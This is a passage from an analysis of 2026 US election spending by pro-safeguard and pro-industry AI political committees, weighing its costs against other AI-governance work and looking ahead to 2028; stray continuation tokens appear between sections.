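A federal safety law will need Republican votes, so advocates have a lot to lose if Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause. Public First has tried to prevent this by supporting Republican candidates and launching, through its nonprofit, a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, July 2026).

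But the movement's best-known candidates, Bores and Scott Wiener, are both Democrats from very liberal districts. Public First's Republican committee accounted for less than a fifth of the $44.4 million that pro-safeguards committees had spent by early November. The other committees mostly helped Democrats or attacked Republicans.

Individual donors face a similar problem, because donations to candidates are public. Neyman believed that the Trump administration was probably holding donations to Democrats against applicants for some federal jobs. He advised people with a realistic chance of an important government job, and no record of giving to Democrats, not to donate to Bores. He thought that for most AI safety researchers without such a record, a donation of around $250 was not worth the damage to their careers. If he was right, donating to candidates can undermine the older strategy of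 putting experts into government.

Election spending can also make enemies on the left. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, complained that the AI safety coalition was too comfortable with AI companies and was "spending a lot of dollars to go after us", meaning people who want to pause AI development. A reader quoted his complaint under Neyman's update. It fits the San Francisco primary, where Public First Action funded a group that opposed Saikat Chakrabarti, who was not an ally of the AI industry.

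### What else the money could do

Neyman guessed that training programmes could produce one additional career in AI governance for $500,000 to $1 million. At that price, the $15 million Public First spent on Bores would have paid for 15 to 30 people to work on AI policy, many of them for decades. Neyman thought having Bores in Congress was worth more than ten such careers. But he was comparing careers with a certain victory, and Public First's spending could only make a victory more likely. If the $15 million raised Bores's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, Public First was paying the equivalent of $75 million per seat, or 75 to 150 careers.

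Neyman had a better argument against spending the money on technical research. He thought that billionaires already funded the most promising projects, and that Bores could bring in about $50 million a year for such research by influencing federal budgets. That estimate seems optimistic for a new member of the House. He thought the best alternative to supporting Bores was building relationships with people already in Congress, which he rated a third to half as valuable, a small difference given how uncertain his other estimates were.

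Not all of the election money would have gone to other safety work. Michael Cohen and some other donors gave because Leading the Future had provoked them, and Anthropic might have kept its $40 million. But donations from people who would otherwise have funded research or training did leave less money for that work.

Some election work costs little money. In April, Neyman guessed that canvassing or phoning strangers would win Bores one vote for every five to ten hours, and that talking to friends in the district might win one vote per hour. At $700 a vote, an hour with friends would be worth a $700 donation, although few people have many undecided friends in Manhattan.

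### Does public concern make the money unnecessary?

The day before the Manhattan primary, Piper (2026) argued in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* that Fairshake's approach had worked because few voters paid attention to crypto, so politicians could give the industry what it wanted without their constituents noticing. AI was different, she wrote, because Americans were "beginning to care intensely" about it. She called Leading the Future "a bet against AI's own importance", made by many of the people building the technology.

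In *Failing the Future*, Leicht also found the strategy less promising than expected, because Leading the Future had more trouble than Fairshake creating "a general congressional climate of fear".

Fairshake's later record weakens the contrast. Voters still paid little attention to crypto in 2026, yet crypto groups lost most of their competitive general elections and failed to stop Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate race after spending $10.3 million against her. The approach may always have been less powerful than it looked. Piper counts Jamaal Bowman's 2024 defeat among three examples of its success, but pro-Israel groups spent several times as much against him as Fairshake's $2 million. White writes that much of the crypto groups' leverage came from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that this dominance is now "significantly diminished".

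Piper was also early in describing how much voters cared, since hardly anyone in 2026 named AI as the main reason for their vote.

Her argument does weaken the case for pro-safeguards spending. If voters punish politicians who side with AI companies, politicians have a reason to support regulation whether or not Public First pays for ads. Eth argued that public opinion would make Public First's money go further, because when large donors support both sides of an issue, politicians will side with the voters. But that means Public First needs only enough money to stop the industry's donations from outweighing public opinion, and spending more than that adds little.

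Public concern helps much less with the details of a safety law. Many voters have a view on data centres, but few will ever have one on whether a developer should report an incident within 72 hours or 15 days, or on who should audit a frontier model. On such questions AI is still a lot like crypto in 2024, and a well-funded industry can win concessions that almost nobody notices. Advocates need money for those fights, but ads about Donald Trump or immigration won't help much. Lobbyists, technical experts and good relations with congressional staff probably will, so additional money may be better spent on these older methods of advocacy.

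### What the two sides have said about 2028

Neither network appears to have announced plans for the 2028 elections. The clearest hints came in the week of Bores's defeat, when Brad Carson of Public First told Politico that he "would welcome another fight like Bores" because the race had drawn attention to AI safety. Politico named Manny Rutinel's race in Colorado as a possible next fight, but Leading the Future never campaigned against Rutinel, who won in November.

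Leading the Future would not tell Politico whether it planned to enter other competitive races. An anonymous source thought the group was unlikely to repeat an attack like the one on Bores, but was not talking specifically about 2028. The group can save its remaining money, about $20 million, for the next campaign, and Greg Brockman has not ruled out giving again.

House members serve two-year terms, so Wiener and Rutinel will both have to defend their seats in 2028. If Leading the Future attacks either of them, Public First will again have to decide how much to spend on keeping its promise of protection.
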